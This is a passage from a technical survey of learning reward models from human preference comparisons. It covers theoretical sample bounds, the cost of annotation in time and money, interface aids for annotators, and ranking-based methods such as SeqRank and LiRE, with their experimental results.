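Option 4 is the best. Options 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so nearly all the answers concern the second weight, and the single comparison between options 2 and 3 is the only evidence about the first. Option 2 is one point worse than option 3 but wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted first weight is positive, options 1 and 2 look good, and the policy picks one of them, which is at least one point worse than picking option 4. The risk of this error stays at 27% however large $n$ becomes.

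A pessimistic method scores each option by the lowest reward that is still compatible with the answers. A single comparison leaves the first weight very uncertain, so options 1 and 2 get low scores. Option 4 depends only on the second weight, which can be estimated precisely from the other $n-1$ answers, so its score approaches 0.1 even though no comparison included it. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In simulations with 10 to 500 answers, the reward estimates improved as the formula predicts, but only the pessimistic policy improved with them.

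Exact pessimism is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the penalty that developers of language models use to keep the trained policy close to the original model, where the comparisons came from, as a rough substitute. Online feedback addresses the same problem in a different way, by letting people mark down option 1 once the agent starts choosing it.

The effect of coverage also appears in real preference data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four public collections of language-model responses, using 10,000 comparisons from each. They kept the language model fixed and learned only a weighted sum of its features, as in Zhu and colleagues' formula. All the tests used prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, one of the four collections, with labels from a separate reward model. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback, 78% after SHP, 75% after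 PKU-SafeRLHF and 74% after HH-RLHF. The last two collections, which focus more on safety, scored lowest on the team's measure of how well the training comparisons determine the reward gaps that matter in the test. SHP scored highest on that measure, but UltraFeedback had larger reward gaps, which also make pairs easier to rank.

### Agents that gather their own data

The bounds so far assume a fixed set of comparisons. In the usual training loop the agent has to find good behaviour as well as learn which behaviour is good. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked how much harder this becomes when the agent gets preferences instead of numeric rewards. They put an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person:

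1. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward for a trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than one fixed reference trajectory.
3. If they agree, the algorithm gets that number and nobody has to answer anything.
4. If they disagree, people compare the trajectory with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward and discards the functions that don't fit.

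The algorithm needs no more practice in the environment than it would with numeric rewards. The number of human answers depends on how complicated the reward is and not on how long the agent trains. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, in which people compare single steps, reaching a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of

$$\frac{H^2 S^2 A^2}{\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2}$$

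answers, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the preference curve and plays the part of $\gamma$. Halving the shortfall again takes four times the answers.

This formula is unsuitable for deciding how many answers to collect. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps, a tolerance of half a point and gaps of at most 1 between steps, it gives about 4 million answers, before constants and logarithmic factors. Simulated robots with far more possible states learned to run using 700 answers. The interface also relies on people answering the same question many times independently, but a real person would probably remember the previous answer.

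Wang and colleagues found that preferences are harder to learn from than rewards in one respect, which is that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the teacher is perfect or if nobody knows how the chance of winning depends on the reward gap. Suppose one action always leads to a mediocre result, and another is equally likely to lead to an excellent or a terrible one. The right choice depends on whether the excellent result is further above the mediocre one than the terrible result is below it, and a perfect teacher's answers never show how large a gap is.

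Much of the difficulty comes from judging whole trajectories, which would also be a problem with numeric scores. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent scored once per trajectory can need exponentially more data than one scored at every step. It also shows that replacing the single score with a preference does not worsen statistical efficiency for tasks without random transitions.

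The remaining disadvantage of preferences compared with numeric rewards comes mostly from the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which converts the reward gap between two options into the probability that one is preferred. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) traces one term in an earlier bound to this curve and removes the term when rewards are numeric. When whole trajectories are compared, the largest possible reward gap grows with the number of steps, so the slope can shrink exponentially with trajectory length. This is one theoretical argument for comparing short segments.

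Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that choosing comparisons sensibly can keep the number of answers needed from growing exponentially with the reward range. They studied language models that collect new comparisons during training, often by comparing a new response with one from a fixed, weaker model. Suppose two candidate responses are worth 10 and 8 points and the weaker model's response is worth 0. The candidates win 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, a difference of about one answer in 3,400. Against a response worth 8, they win 88% and 50% of the time, so a few dozen answers can separate them. Chen and colleagues therefore train in stages and use the model from each stage as the opponent in the next. Their bound on the number of answers grows only polynomially with the reward range. All earlier bounds for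 this setting grew exponentially, and some researchers had suspected that this was unavoidable.

### Rewards that are smooth but not linear

In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) replaced the strong assumption of a short list of known features with smoothness, meaning that similar situations have similar rewards and consequences. They measure similarity with a function called a kernel, which in effect gives the model infinitely many features. In each of $K$ episodes, the agent runs two policies from the same starting point, and a person gives one answer about which trajectory was better.

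They measure success by regret, the total reward that the agent loses over all the episodes compared with always using the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode approaches zero. Theirs is the first algorithm with this guarantee for preferences and all kernels in the Matérn family, a standard set that ranges from rough to very smooth. The guaranteed average loss falls in proportion to

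$$K^{-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}}$$

where $\beta = 1 + 2\nu/m$, $\nu$ measures smoothness, and $m$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and an action. For extremely smooth rewards the exponent approaches −½, which is the square-root law. At $\beta = 3$, halving the average loss takes 64 times as many answers, and at $\beta = 2$ it takes 4,096 times as many. Rough rewards in many dimensions can therefore make the returns from extra feedback diminish far faster than they do in the linear case. These are guarantees and not measurements, and Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could improve on the rate.

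### Ratings or comparisons

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, examined when comparisons would be better than ratings, even though a comparison yields at most one bit. They assume that ratings are biased but that a better option still gets a higher rating on average. In their main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward. Options worth 0.1 and 0 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0, which makes an already small difference ten times smaller.

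Averaging $n$ ratings reduces the random error as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Undoing the squaring takes another square root, so in the worst case the policy's shortfall falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many ratings. If comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, the shortfall of a policy learned from them falls as $n^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

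The advantage of comparisons comes entirely from assuming that the bias affects ratings and not comparisons. Ji and colleagues also analyzed a case with two options in which people compare the same distorted rewards that they would report as ratings. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in a rating. The number of ratings needed is then less than $0.25\sigma^2$ times the number of comparisons, so fewer ratings than comparisons are needed whenever $\sigma^2$ is 4 or less. Because comparisons have done well in practice, Ji and colleagues consider it reasonable to believe that people's comparisons are less biased. That is plausible, and they cite studies in which people chose accurately among small sets of options, but it can only be established by an experiment that collects both ratings and comparisons from the same people, not by the mathematics.

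### What the assumptions leave out

Deep reward models learn their own features, and the guarantees for them are much weaker. When Zhu and colleagues allowed the reward to depend nonlinearly on its parameters, their bound on the error gained a term that does not shrink with more comparisons. The error itself may still shrink, because the true parameters minimise the loss when data are unlimited, but nobody had shown how quickly training approaches them.

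The Bradley-Terry model may also be wrong. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated answers that followed the model and on answers that they had altered so that no set of scores could reproduce them. The alteration left the closest Bradley-Terry fit unchanged. The table shows the average error in the predicted chance of winning, in percentage points:

| Comparisons | Answers follow Bradley-Terry | Answers violate it |
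|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The learned scores moved towards the same target whether the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model or violated it. With the most comparisons, the scores were at least as close to the target when the answers violated the model, but the predictions were more than twice as far off, because even the target scores predict such answers badly. More comparisons bring the reward model closer to the best Bradley-Terry fit, but they cannot correct the errors in that fit.

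Even in the column where the model is correct, the error fell more slowly than the square-root law predicts. The number of comparisons grew 1,024-fold, which should have cut the error by a factor of 32, but it fell by a factor of only 2.5. The bounds assume that training finds the best possible fit to the answers, and training a neural network may not.

If people's preferences form a cycle, there may be no best policy in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues look for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that is preferred at least half the time over any other. If three gaits beat one another in a cycle, all equally strongly, this policy chooses each gait a third of the time. When people judge only how a trajectory ends, the number of comparisons in their bound for small tasks grows as $S^2 A H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The bound does not depend on the slope of the preference curve, since there is no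 reward to recover, but halving the shortfall $\varepsilon$ still takes four times as many comparisons.

When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, its closest fit shifts during online training as the policy improves and people compare different pairs. Old answers can then pull the reward model towards a fit that suited earlier behaviour. Discarding them, as Christiano and colleagues did in their Atari runs, avoids this but limits $n$, so the random error stops shrinking.

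## What a comparison costs in time and money

Under the square-root law, halving a reward model's error takes about four times as many comparisons. Whether that is affordable depends on the price per comparison, which ranges from under two cents for a pair of short game clips to $86 for a pair of professional documents.

### Labour and computing in 2017

Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The team made the comparisons quick by giving the contractors a written guide to what to look for in each task and having them answer with the arrow keys. The guide's instruction for the hopper was to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and to use height to settle near-ties. The contractors also had to play each Atari game for five minutes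 before judging it, because short clips make little sense to someone who has never seen the game.

The team estimated that the labour for 5,000 Atari answers cost about $36, or five hours at the US minimum wage. Training took a day on a rented machine with one graphics card, which cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further was already bringing diminishing returns. They estimated that learning a reward model had cut the need for human feedback roughly a thousandfold, so at the same wage it saved about $36,000. A method that needed no answers at all would save only $36 of the remaining $61.

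Besides costing wages, online feedback ties annotators to the agent's training schedule. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, annotators labelled a batch of clips about every six hours, and the agent completed about 12 of its 500 rounds of training in that time. At that pace, a full run takes more than ten days, and the nine hours of labelling are split into about forty sessions of around 12 minutes each.

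### Current prices and harder questions

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) is a useful guide to current wages, although its participants labelled TikTok comments for hate speech instead of making comparisons. They earned £9 an hour through Prolific, a recruitment website that charged a further third in fees, bringing the total to about $16 an hour. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives a rental price of $1.75 an hour for an L40S, a much newer graphics card than the one used in 2017.

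At these prices, five hours of Atari comparisons cost $80 and a day on the card costs $42. The newer card should also finish sooner. Labour therefore now costs at least twice as much as computing, up from about one and a half times, but both sums are still small.

Harder questions increase the time far more. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds per decision, much of it spent reading captions. Comparing was not significantly faster than rating captions directly, probably because a comparison involves about twice as much reading. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people judging chatbot responses, and they averaged 56 to 57 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers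 to a deliberately difficult question about a document.

Comparisons that only a professional can make take the most time and money. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced lawyers, nurses, engineers and others judge work by AI models and by people in their own occupation. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation, though the team thinks that wage is too low for experts of this calibre.

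The table prices 5,000 answers of each kind. It uses $16 an hour throughout, except for the professionals.

| What people judge | Time per answer | Labour for 5,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short Atari clips | 3.6 seconds | $80 |
| Image captions | 10 seconds | $220 |
| Chatbot responses | 57 seconds | $1,270 |
| Long answers about a document | 419 seconds | $9,300 |
| Professional work | 109 minutes | $430,000 |

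Actual wage costs would be higher because the chatbot timings leave out pauses of more than 30 seconds, and CH-Wang and colleagues dropped unusually long times to reduce the effect of breaks.

The chatbot row works out to 25 cents an answer. That is within the $0.10 to $0.70 that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports for its own preference pairs, which took 10 seconds to 5 minutes each. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use a much higher figure of $1.30 per sample. To estimate the cost of commissioning such data again, they divided the $60,000 or more that a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers by the number of samples collected. Labels from an AI model cost them one or two cents per sample, including the text being judged.

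Computing for a small language model costs almost nothing compared with human feedback. *Balancing the Budget* trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples in about an hour on one GPU, for $1.75. (The paper's figure of $0.00001 per example is too low by a factor of 17.) At that rate, 5,000 chatbot comparisons cost over a thousand times as much as the training run that uses them. The run adjusted only a small set of added weights and involved no reinforcement learning, so the ratio would be much lower for a large model trained in full. Still, the 2017 conclusion about diminishing returns doesn't carry over to text that takes minutes to read, because it depended on questions that anyone could answer in four seconds.

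Labelling is also slow in robotics. *ARM* (2026) describes a study in which five annotators labelled recordings of robot arms doing long manipulation tasks. When they only marked whether the robot was making progress, standing still or going backwards, they labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, or nearly two minutes per sample. Marking exactly where each subtask began and ended took almost five minutes per sample.

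### How long a clip should be

The experimenter can choose how much behaviour to show in each question. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. They chose a clip length based on how long people took to answer. People needed a while to understand the situation even when clips were very short, but for longer clips the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

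The team therefore looked for the shortest clip length at which comparison time had begun to grow in proportion to length. Lengthening a clip shorter than this adds information and takes almost no extra time, while doubling a longer one doubles the time but makes the answer less than twice as useful. Single frames are a poor choice by this reasoning, since people compare them only slightly faster than short clips. In the robotics tasks, matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons of single frames.

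The best clip length varies with the task. In Q\*bert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that clips as short as 1.7 seconds were confusing and hard to judge.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, derived a similar trade-off theoretically. Their algorithm trains the policy directly on segment comparisons, without a reward model, and their bound on its error gets worse if segments are too short or too long. They assume that people judge a segment partly by guessing how well the agent will do after it ends. This guess affects their judgment more when the segment is short, so mistakes in it matter more. Long segments yield fewer answers for the same viewing time, because each comparison produces only one. A small experiment with different segment lengths agreed with the theory.

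Simulations in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also suggest that what happens after a clip ends matters most when the clip is short. The paper compared the usual synthetic teacher with one that judged how far the agent's actions fell short of the best possible ones, which takes later consequences into account. With error-free answers, the second teacher produced better agents at most clip lengths between 1 and 10 steps, and the two were about equal at 20 steps.

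### What a hundred comparisons do to people

Each answer takes only a few seconds, but there are hundreds to give. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) studied what this work is like and whether a better interface helps. They first watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moves a can from one table to another. Participants were unsure what to look for, missed details such as small collisions, and got bored, with one calling the job "incredibly tedious".

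The main study had 42 participants, split evenly between two interfaces. Each person judged 105 different pairs, and 10 of these came up a second time as a check on consistency. One group saw two videos side by side with a progress bar. The other used FARPLS, which adds several aids:

- Buttons jump to key moments, such as a collision or the point where the robot releases the can.
- Charts show when a feature of a video, such as its speed, is unusual for the collection.
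- Early pairs cover very different kinds of behaviour, so that people can work out their criteria.
- After each repeated pair, a message praises consistent answers or suggests a rest.

| | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Total answering time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Time per answer | 11.7 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

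The aids made people slower, more consistent and less bored, and all three differences were statistically significant. Mental effort and confidence did not differ significantly, so people with the plain interface were about as sure of their answers as the others, despite contradicting themselves almost twice as often. Many had also ignored relevant features, with 14 of the 21 overlooking contact force and 8 overlooking the angle of the gripper.

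Annotators took less time per pair as they gained practice, so a new annotator's first answers take the longest. Fatigue did not visibly slow them. Time per pair rose slightly at the end in the FARPLS group, but Lyu and colleagues attribute this to harder pairs. These people answered for only 20 to 30 minutes, though, so the study can't show whether fatigue would slow them over the five hours of answering that an Atari game took.

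### When a slower question is worth asking

A simple model brings these figures together. If people give $n$ answers that take $t$ seconds each, at an hourly wage of $w$ including fees, and computing costs $C$, then

$$\text{total cost} = \frac{n \, t \, w}{3600} + C$$

In the walking task described earlier, going from 500 to 1,000 answers raised the two-legged walker's score from 0.74 to 0.85. At four seconds an answer and $16 an hour, the extra 500 answers cost $9. They would cost $127 if each took as long as judging a chatbot response, and $43,000 at the price of a professional review.

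The model also shows when to replace a quick question with a slower one. Suppose that an agent needs $n_1$ quick answers or $n_2$ slow ones to reach the same performance. If the same people answer both and computing costs the same, the slow question is cheaper when

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} > \frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The hourly wage does not affect whether a slower question saves money. A question that takes three times as long to answer saves money only if it cuts the number of answers needed by more than a factor of three. The saving as a share of the total bill also depends on computing costs. Halving the labour would have cut the 2017 Atari bill by 30%, but would cut the bill for the chatbot comparisons by almost half.

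Annotators could be asked richer questions, since comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour, according to Ibarz and colleagues. CH-Wang and colleagues tried to get more information from the same reading time. Their annotators chose between two long answers, but also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version formed a training pair with the previous one.

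The full procedure took 455 seconds, compared with 419 for a plain choice, so it needed to be only 9% more useful to justify the extra time. It also produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, which reduced the time per pair to about 44 seconds, though the team warns that this figure overstates the method's advantage. With 277 pairs each, the model trained on plain choices had an Elo rating (a scale borrowed from chess) of 1,465, and the model trained on rewrites had 1,620, which corresponds to winning about 71% of direct comparisons. Nearly all the benefit came from the quality of the pairs rather than their number, since using all 1,303 rewritten pairs raised the rating only to 1,634, and the extra gain was not statistically significant.

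Explanations do not always add so little time. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, participants went back over their judgments and explained them aloud, which brought the total to about six minutes per item. An explained judgment would have to be worth about six plain ones to justify that time. The highlighting added little time because people did it during reading that they had to do anyway. In *ARM*, marking subtask boundaries took two and a half times as long as the three-way progress label and gave a less accurate picture of the robot's progress.

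The case for FARPLS is less clear-cut. Its aids add 39% to the time per answer, so they have to make each answer at least 39% more useful. If every answer has the same independent chance $e$ of being reversed, the 79% agreement on repeated pairs without the aids implies a flip rate of 12%, and the 89% with them implies 6%. For closely matched pairs, the number of answers needed is proportional to $1/(1-2e)^2$, so a FARPLS answer is worth about 1.34 plain ones. The gain in consistency alone almost makes up for the extra time. The aids could be more useful than this if they also correct mistakes that people make every time, such as ignoring contact force, because agreement on repeated pairs doesn't measure those. Lyu and colleagues did not have enough data to train a reward model and test this.

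## Rankings built from comparisons

The FARPLS aids make each answer more reliable but slower. Software can instead keep the questions quick and infer more preferences from the answers. If a person prefers segment A to B and B to C, the software can add the pair A over C without asking, and a ranking provides many such pairs.

### What sorting adds

One way to build a ranking is to run a sorting algorithm with a person making each comparison. Binary insertion sort, for example, adds one segment at a time. Suppose seven segments are already ranked from worst to best. The person first compares the new segment with the fourth, the middle one. If the new one is better, they compare it with the sixth, and then with the fifth or the seventh. Three comparisons are enough to find its place.

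Each answer roughly halves the number of possible places, so longer lists need only a few more answers per segment. The second segment takes one answer, the next two take at most two each, the next four at most three, the next eight at most four and the next sixteen at most five. Sorting 32 segments therefore takes at most

$$1 + 2\times 2 + 4\times 3 + 8\times 4 + 16\times 5 = 129$$

answers. The finished list contains 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 ordered pairs, or 3.8 training pairs per answer.

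These pairs carry much less information than 496 separate answers, because the 31 pairs of neighbours in the list imply all the others. A complete order of 32 segments carries at most $\log_2(32!)$, or about 118 bits, while 129 yes-or-no answers could carry 129 bits. Sorting also shows people only 32 segments, whereas 129 separate questions would show them 258. If the agent's behaviour varies widely, 32 segments may leave much of it unjudged.

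### Comparing with the last segment or the best one

In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Hwang, Lee and colleagues introduced SeqRank, which builds partial rankings and has two versions.

In sequential comparison, the person compares each new segment with the one before it. If the second segment beats the first and the third beats the second, the software infers that the third beats the first. If the fourth then loses to the third, the answers don't show how the fourth compares with the first two. When segments are in random order and there are no ties, this method produces an average of $1/(e-2)$, or about 1.39, training pairs per answer.

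In root comparison, the person compares each new segment with the best one so far. If the new segment wins, it must also be better than everything the old best had beaten, while a loss yields only one pair. The $n$-th segment wins with probability $1/n$ and then yields $n-1$ pairs, so it yields $2(1 - 1/n)$ pairs on average. Over 100 answers this adds up to about 192 pairs, or nearly two per answer.

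Hwang and colleagues tested both versions with a synthetic teacher and ten runs per task. On six Meta-World tasks, agents trained on separate comparisons succeeded in 66% of attempts on average. Sequential comparison raised this to 67% and root comparison to 82%. On five walking, running and hopping tasks, root comparison raised the average return by 29%. But nearly two thirds of that gain came from one four-legged robot, whose return rose from 354 to 729.

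The weak result for sequential comparison on the robot arm shows that extra pairs do not guarantee a better agent. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the dependence between derived pairs may have hurt the reward model's accuracy on new segments. The questions in root comparison are also different because each includes the best behaviour found so far, which may explain some of the method's advantage.

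Derived pairs do not remove diminishing returns, at least in theory. Hwang and colleagues' upper bound on the reward model's error shrinks at the same rate for root comparison as for separate comparisons, and slightly more slowly for sequential comparison.

### Longer lists

LiRE, the 2024 method of Choi and colleagues, sorts segments fully and allows ties:

1. The software draws one segment at random to start a list.
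2. It draws another, and the person compares it with a member of the middle group in the list.
3. If the person calls the two equal, the new segment joins that group. If not, the search moves to the better or the worse half, until the segment joins a group or forms a new one.
4. After 100 answers the software starts a new list, so 500 answers produce five lists.
5. The reward model trains on every pair within each list, including tied pairs.

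The ties save many answers. A typical list held about 47 segments in nine groups, which gives 1,081 pairs from 100 answers. Sorting 47 segments without any ties could take 219 answers. The table shows what 500 answers produce with each method:

| Method | Training pairs | Different segments |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comparisons | 500 | 1,000 |
| SeqRank, sequential | about 1,100 | 501 |
| LiRE | about 5,700 | about 237 |

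SeqRank yielded 2.2 pairs per answer, more than the theoretical 1.39, probably because Choi and colleagues allowed ties, which let a chain continue. LiRE yielded 11.3 pairs per answer, but it covers less than a quarter as many segments as separate comparisons do.

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE offline on eight Meta-World tasks. The stored behaviour came from agents partway through training, most of which succeeded in about half of their attempts or fewer by the end of the recording. A synthetic teacher compared segments of 25 steps and declared a tie when their rewards differed by less than 12.5 points, out of a possible 250. These are the success rates, in per cent, averaged over six runs:

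| Task | Separate, 500 answers | Separate, 1,000 | LiRE, 500 | LiRE, 1,000 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 10 | 9 | 67 | 83 | 88 |
| Press a button over a wall | 0 | 1 | 79 | 81 | 56 |
| Close a box | 10 | 17 | 52 | 89 | 93 |
| Turn a dial | 50 | 59 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| Pull a lever | 51 | 51 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Open a drawer | 98 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Sweep an object | 80 | 91 | 78 | 76 | 98 |
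| Sweep an object into a hole | 25 | 26 | 49 | 58 | 79 |
| Average | 40 | 44 | 75 | 83 | 86 |

With 1,000 answers, LiRE scored within about three points of training on the true reward, while standard training on separate pairwise comparisons reached about half that level. Doubling the number of answers added eight points for LiRE and three for separate comparisons. The exception is the sweeping task, where separate comparisons were slightly ahead at 500 answers and clearly ahead at 1,000.

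Choi and colleagues varied the number of answers from 50 to 2,000 on three of the tasks (closing the box, pressing the button over the wall and sweeping into the hole). Standard pairwise training stayed below 50% success on all three, even with 2,000 answers. On the button task, LiRE with 100 answers beat both training on 2,000 separate comparisons and training on the true reward.

LiRE differs from standard pairwise training in more than its rankings, so although these curves suggest that collecting more separate comparisons barely helps, they don't establish it.

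### The score function and the length of training

LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the rewards themselves:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{R(A)}{R(A) + R(B)}$$

The software keeps the rewards positive so that the result is a valid probability. With summed rewards of 3 and 2, the chance that A wins is 60%, compared with 73% under the standard formula. To reach 73%, A's reward has to be 2.7 times B's rather than one point higher. Segments that the standard formula would score at 1, 2 and 3 therefore end up at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The order is the same, but the gaps near the top are much wider, so the policy gains more reward by choosing the best behaviour over the merely good.

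This linear score function requires no rankings and no extra answers, so a team that collects separate comparisons can use it too. Choi and colleagues tested all four combinations with 500 answers. The figures are again success rates in per cent:

| Task | Separate, standard score | Separate, linear score | Ranked, standard score | Ranked, linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 50 | 77 | 66 | 79 |
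| Sweep into a hole | 25 | 50 | 25 | 49 |
| Press a button from above | 10 | 37 | 13 | 67 |
| Close a box | 10 | 11 | 23 | 52 |
| Press a button over a wall | 0 | 8 | 1 | 79 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 40 | 54 | 46 | 75 |

The linear score explains nearly all of LiRE's advantage on the dial task, where separate comparisons with that score came within two points of LiRE, and on the task of sweeping into the hole. On the box task, the linear score alone did almost nothing, and the improvement came from ranking, which worked much better with the linear score than without it. On the task with the button over the wall, the advantage required both. Averaged over all eight tasks, before rounding, the linear score alone added 13 points, ranking alone added 5, and the two together added 34.

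Another test kept the linear score and the 500 answers fixed and varied only the length of the lists. On the lever task, success was 70% with separate comparisons, 93% with 20 answers per list and 99% with a single list of 500. On the button task without the wall, it rose from 37% with separate comparisons to 78% with a single list. Longer lists covered fewer different segments, but this evidently did little harm on these two tasks.

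Longer lists may also have helped by giving the reward model more training. In the main experiments, it made 300 passes through its training pairs in batches of 512, so 500 separate pairs gave it one update per pass, while 5,700 derived pairs gave it about 12. When Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,000 passes and the same 500 answers, average success with standard pairwise training on separate comparisons rose from 40% to 57%. Collecting another 500 answers had raised it only to 44%. The 57% also beat the 46% that rankings with the standard score had reached after 300 passes.

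Rankings also improved with longer training, to 75% with the standard score and 81% with the linear one. The linear score therefore matters less after long training, but with the standard score, rankings still lead separate comparisons by 18 points. The 81% average may include a copying error, because the published results for two of its tasks, the button tasks, are identical, including the spread between runs.

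The flat curve up to 2,000 answers therefore shows that a briefly trained reward model with the standard score made poor use of separate comparisons. It doesn't show that separate comparisons contain too little information. Choi and colleagues also found that LiRE with 200 answers beat standard pairwise training with 1,000 on seven of eight tasks. LiRE again used both the ranking and the linear score, so the fivefold reduction in answers can't be attributed to ranking alone.

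Pairwise learning can catch up with ranking on some tasks without more answers, as it did on the dial. On the box and the button over the wall, it remained well behind in every version tested on these recordings with 500 answers. Its best results were 47% on the box, from a method that selects pairs on which several reward models disagree, and 25% on the button, compared with 83% and 79% for ranking. Choi and colleagues did not combine separate comparisons, the linear score and long training, which would be the fairest baseline for LiRE.

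### Fitting a ranking whole or as pairs

Splitting a ranking into pairs is convenient, because the reward model can then use the ordinary pairwise loss. The alternative is to fit the whole ranking at once, usually with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best segment, then the best of those left, and so on. For three segments,

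$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}+e^{R(C)}} \times \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(B)}+e^{R(C)}}$$

With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the first factor is 0.67 and the second is 0.73, so this ranking has a probability of 49%.

Splitting the ranking treats A over B, B over C and A over C as three independent answers, with a joint probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or 47%. The two figures differ because independent answers can form a cycle, which no ranking can contain. With these rewards, the probability of a cycle in the split version is 13%.

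Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods approach the true reward as the number of rankings grows, provided that people rank as the Plackett-Luce model assumes and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With enough rankings, fitting the whole ranking gives estimates that vary less than those from splitting it. In their simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine options, fitting the whole ranking had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine options. Their error bound for limited data is lower for splitting, but they attribute this to a loose analysis of the whole-ranking fit.

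The advantage did not carry over to LiRE. When Choi and colleagues trained on rankings with a listwise loss, the average success rate was 67% with 500 answers and 70% with 1,000, compared with 75% and 83% when they split the rankings into pairs. This was an imperfect test of the theory because their listwise loss took ten segments at a time and used only each one's chance of being ranked first, and their teacher had little of the randomness that the Plackett-Luce model assumes.

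The listwise loss helps explain the exception in LiRE's results. On sweeping, the listwise loss achieved 99% success with either budget, against 78% and 76% for the split pairs. The rankings evidently contained the information the agent needed, but the pairwise loss with the linear score did not use it. The best policies during training with the pairwise loss were also competitive, although the reported figures average the last five.

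*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) had already shown the benefit of a full ranking over a simple choice. The study simulated a person who answered 25 questions about driving a car or landing a spacecraft. Each question showed three or five trajectories, and the simulated person picked only the best in one condition and ranked them all in the other. The software tried to recover the weights that the person placed on features such as speed and distance from other cars.

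Rankings brought the software significantly closer to the true weights in both tasks. Ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking the best of five. This fits the number of possible answers, which is six for ranking three items, five for picking the best of five, and 120 for ranking all five.

As the word-labelling experiment showed, counting questions understates the work of ranking if a person has to produce the whole order at once. Palan and colleagues had another reason to limit the number of questions, because in their trial with a physical robot the software took about 45 seconds to generate each one. Long lists are also hard to judge, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options. SeqRank and LiRE avoid this problem by showing only two segments at a time.

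### Ties, contradictions and wrong answers

Derived pairs are correct only if people's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. SeqRank and LiRE both assume this. LiRE also assumes that ties are transitive, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.

Small differences can break the rule for ties. If three segments are worth 100, 110 and 120 points and a teacher can't distinguish gaps of less than 12.5, the teacher will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the third to the first. LiRE's synthetic teacher behaves this way, so some of the tied pairs in the experiments were probably wrong, though the results were still good.

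LiRE's performance fell when Choi and colleagues raised the threshold, which made the teacher call more pairs equal, and improved when they lowered it. With a threshold of 25 points on the button task, its performance was similar to that of separate comparisons with the linear score. If people can't see much difference between segments, most segments end up in a few large groups, and the ranking adds little.

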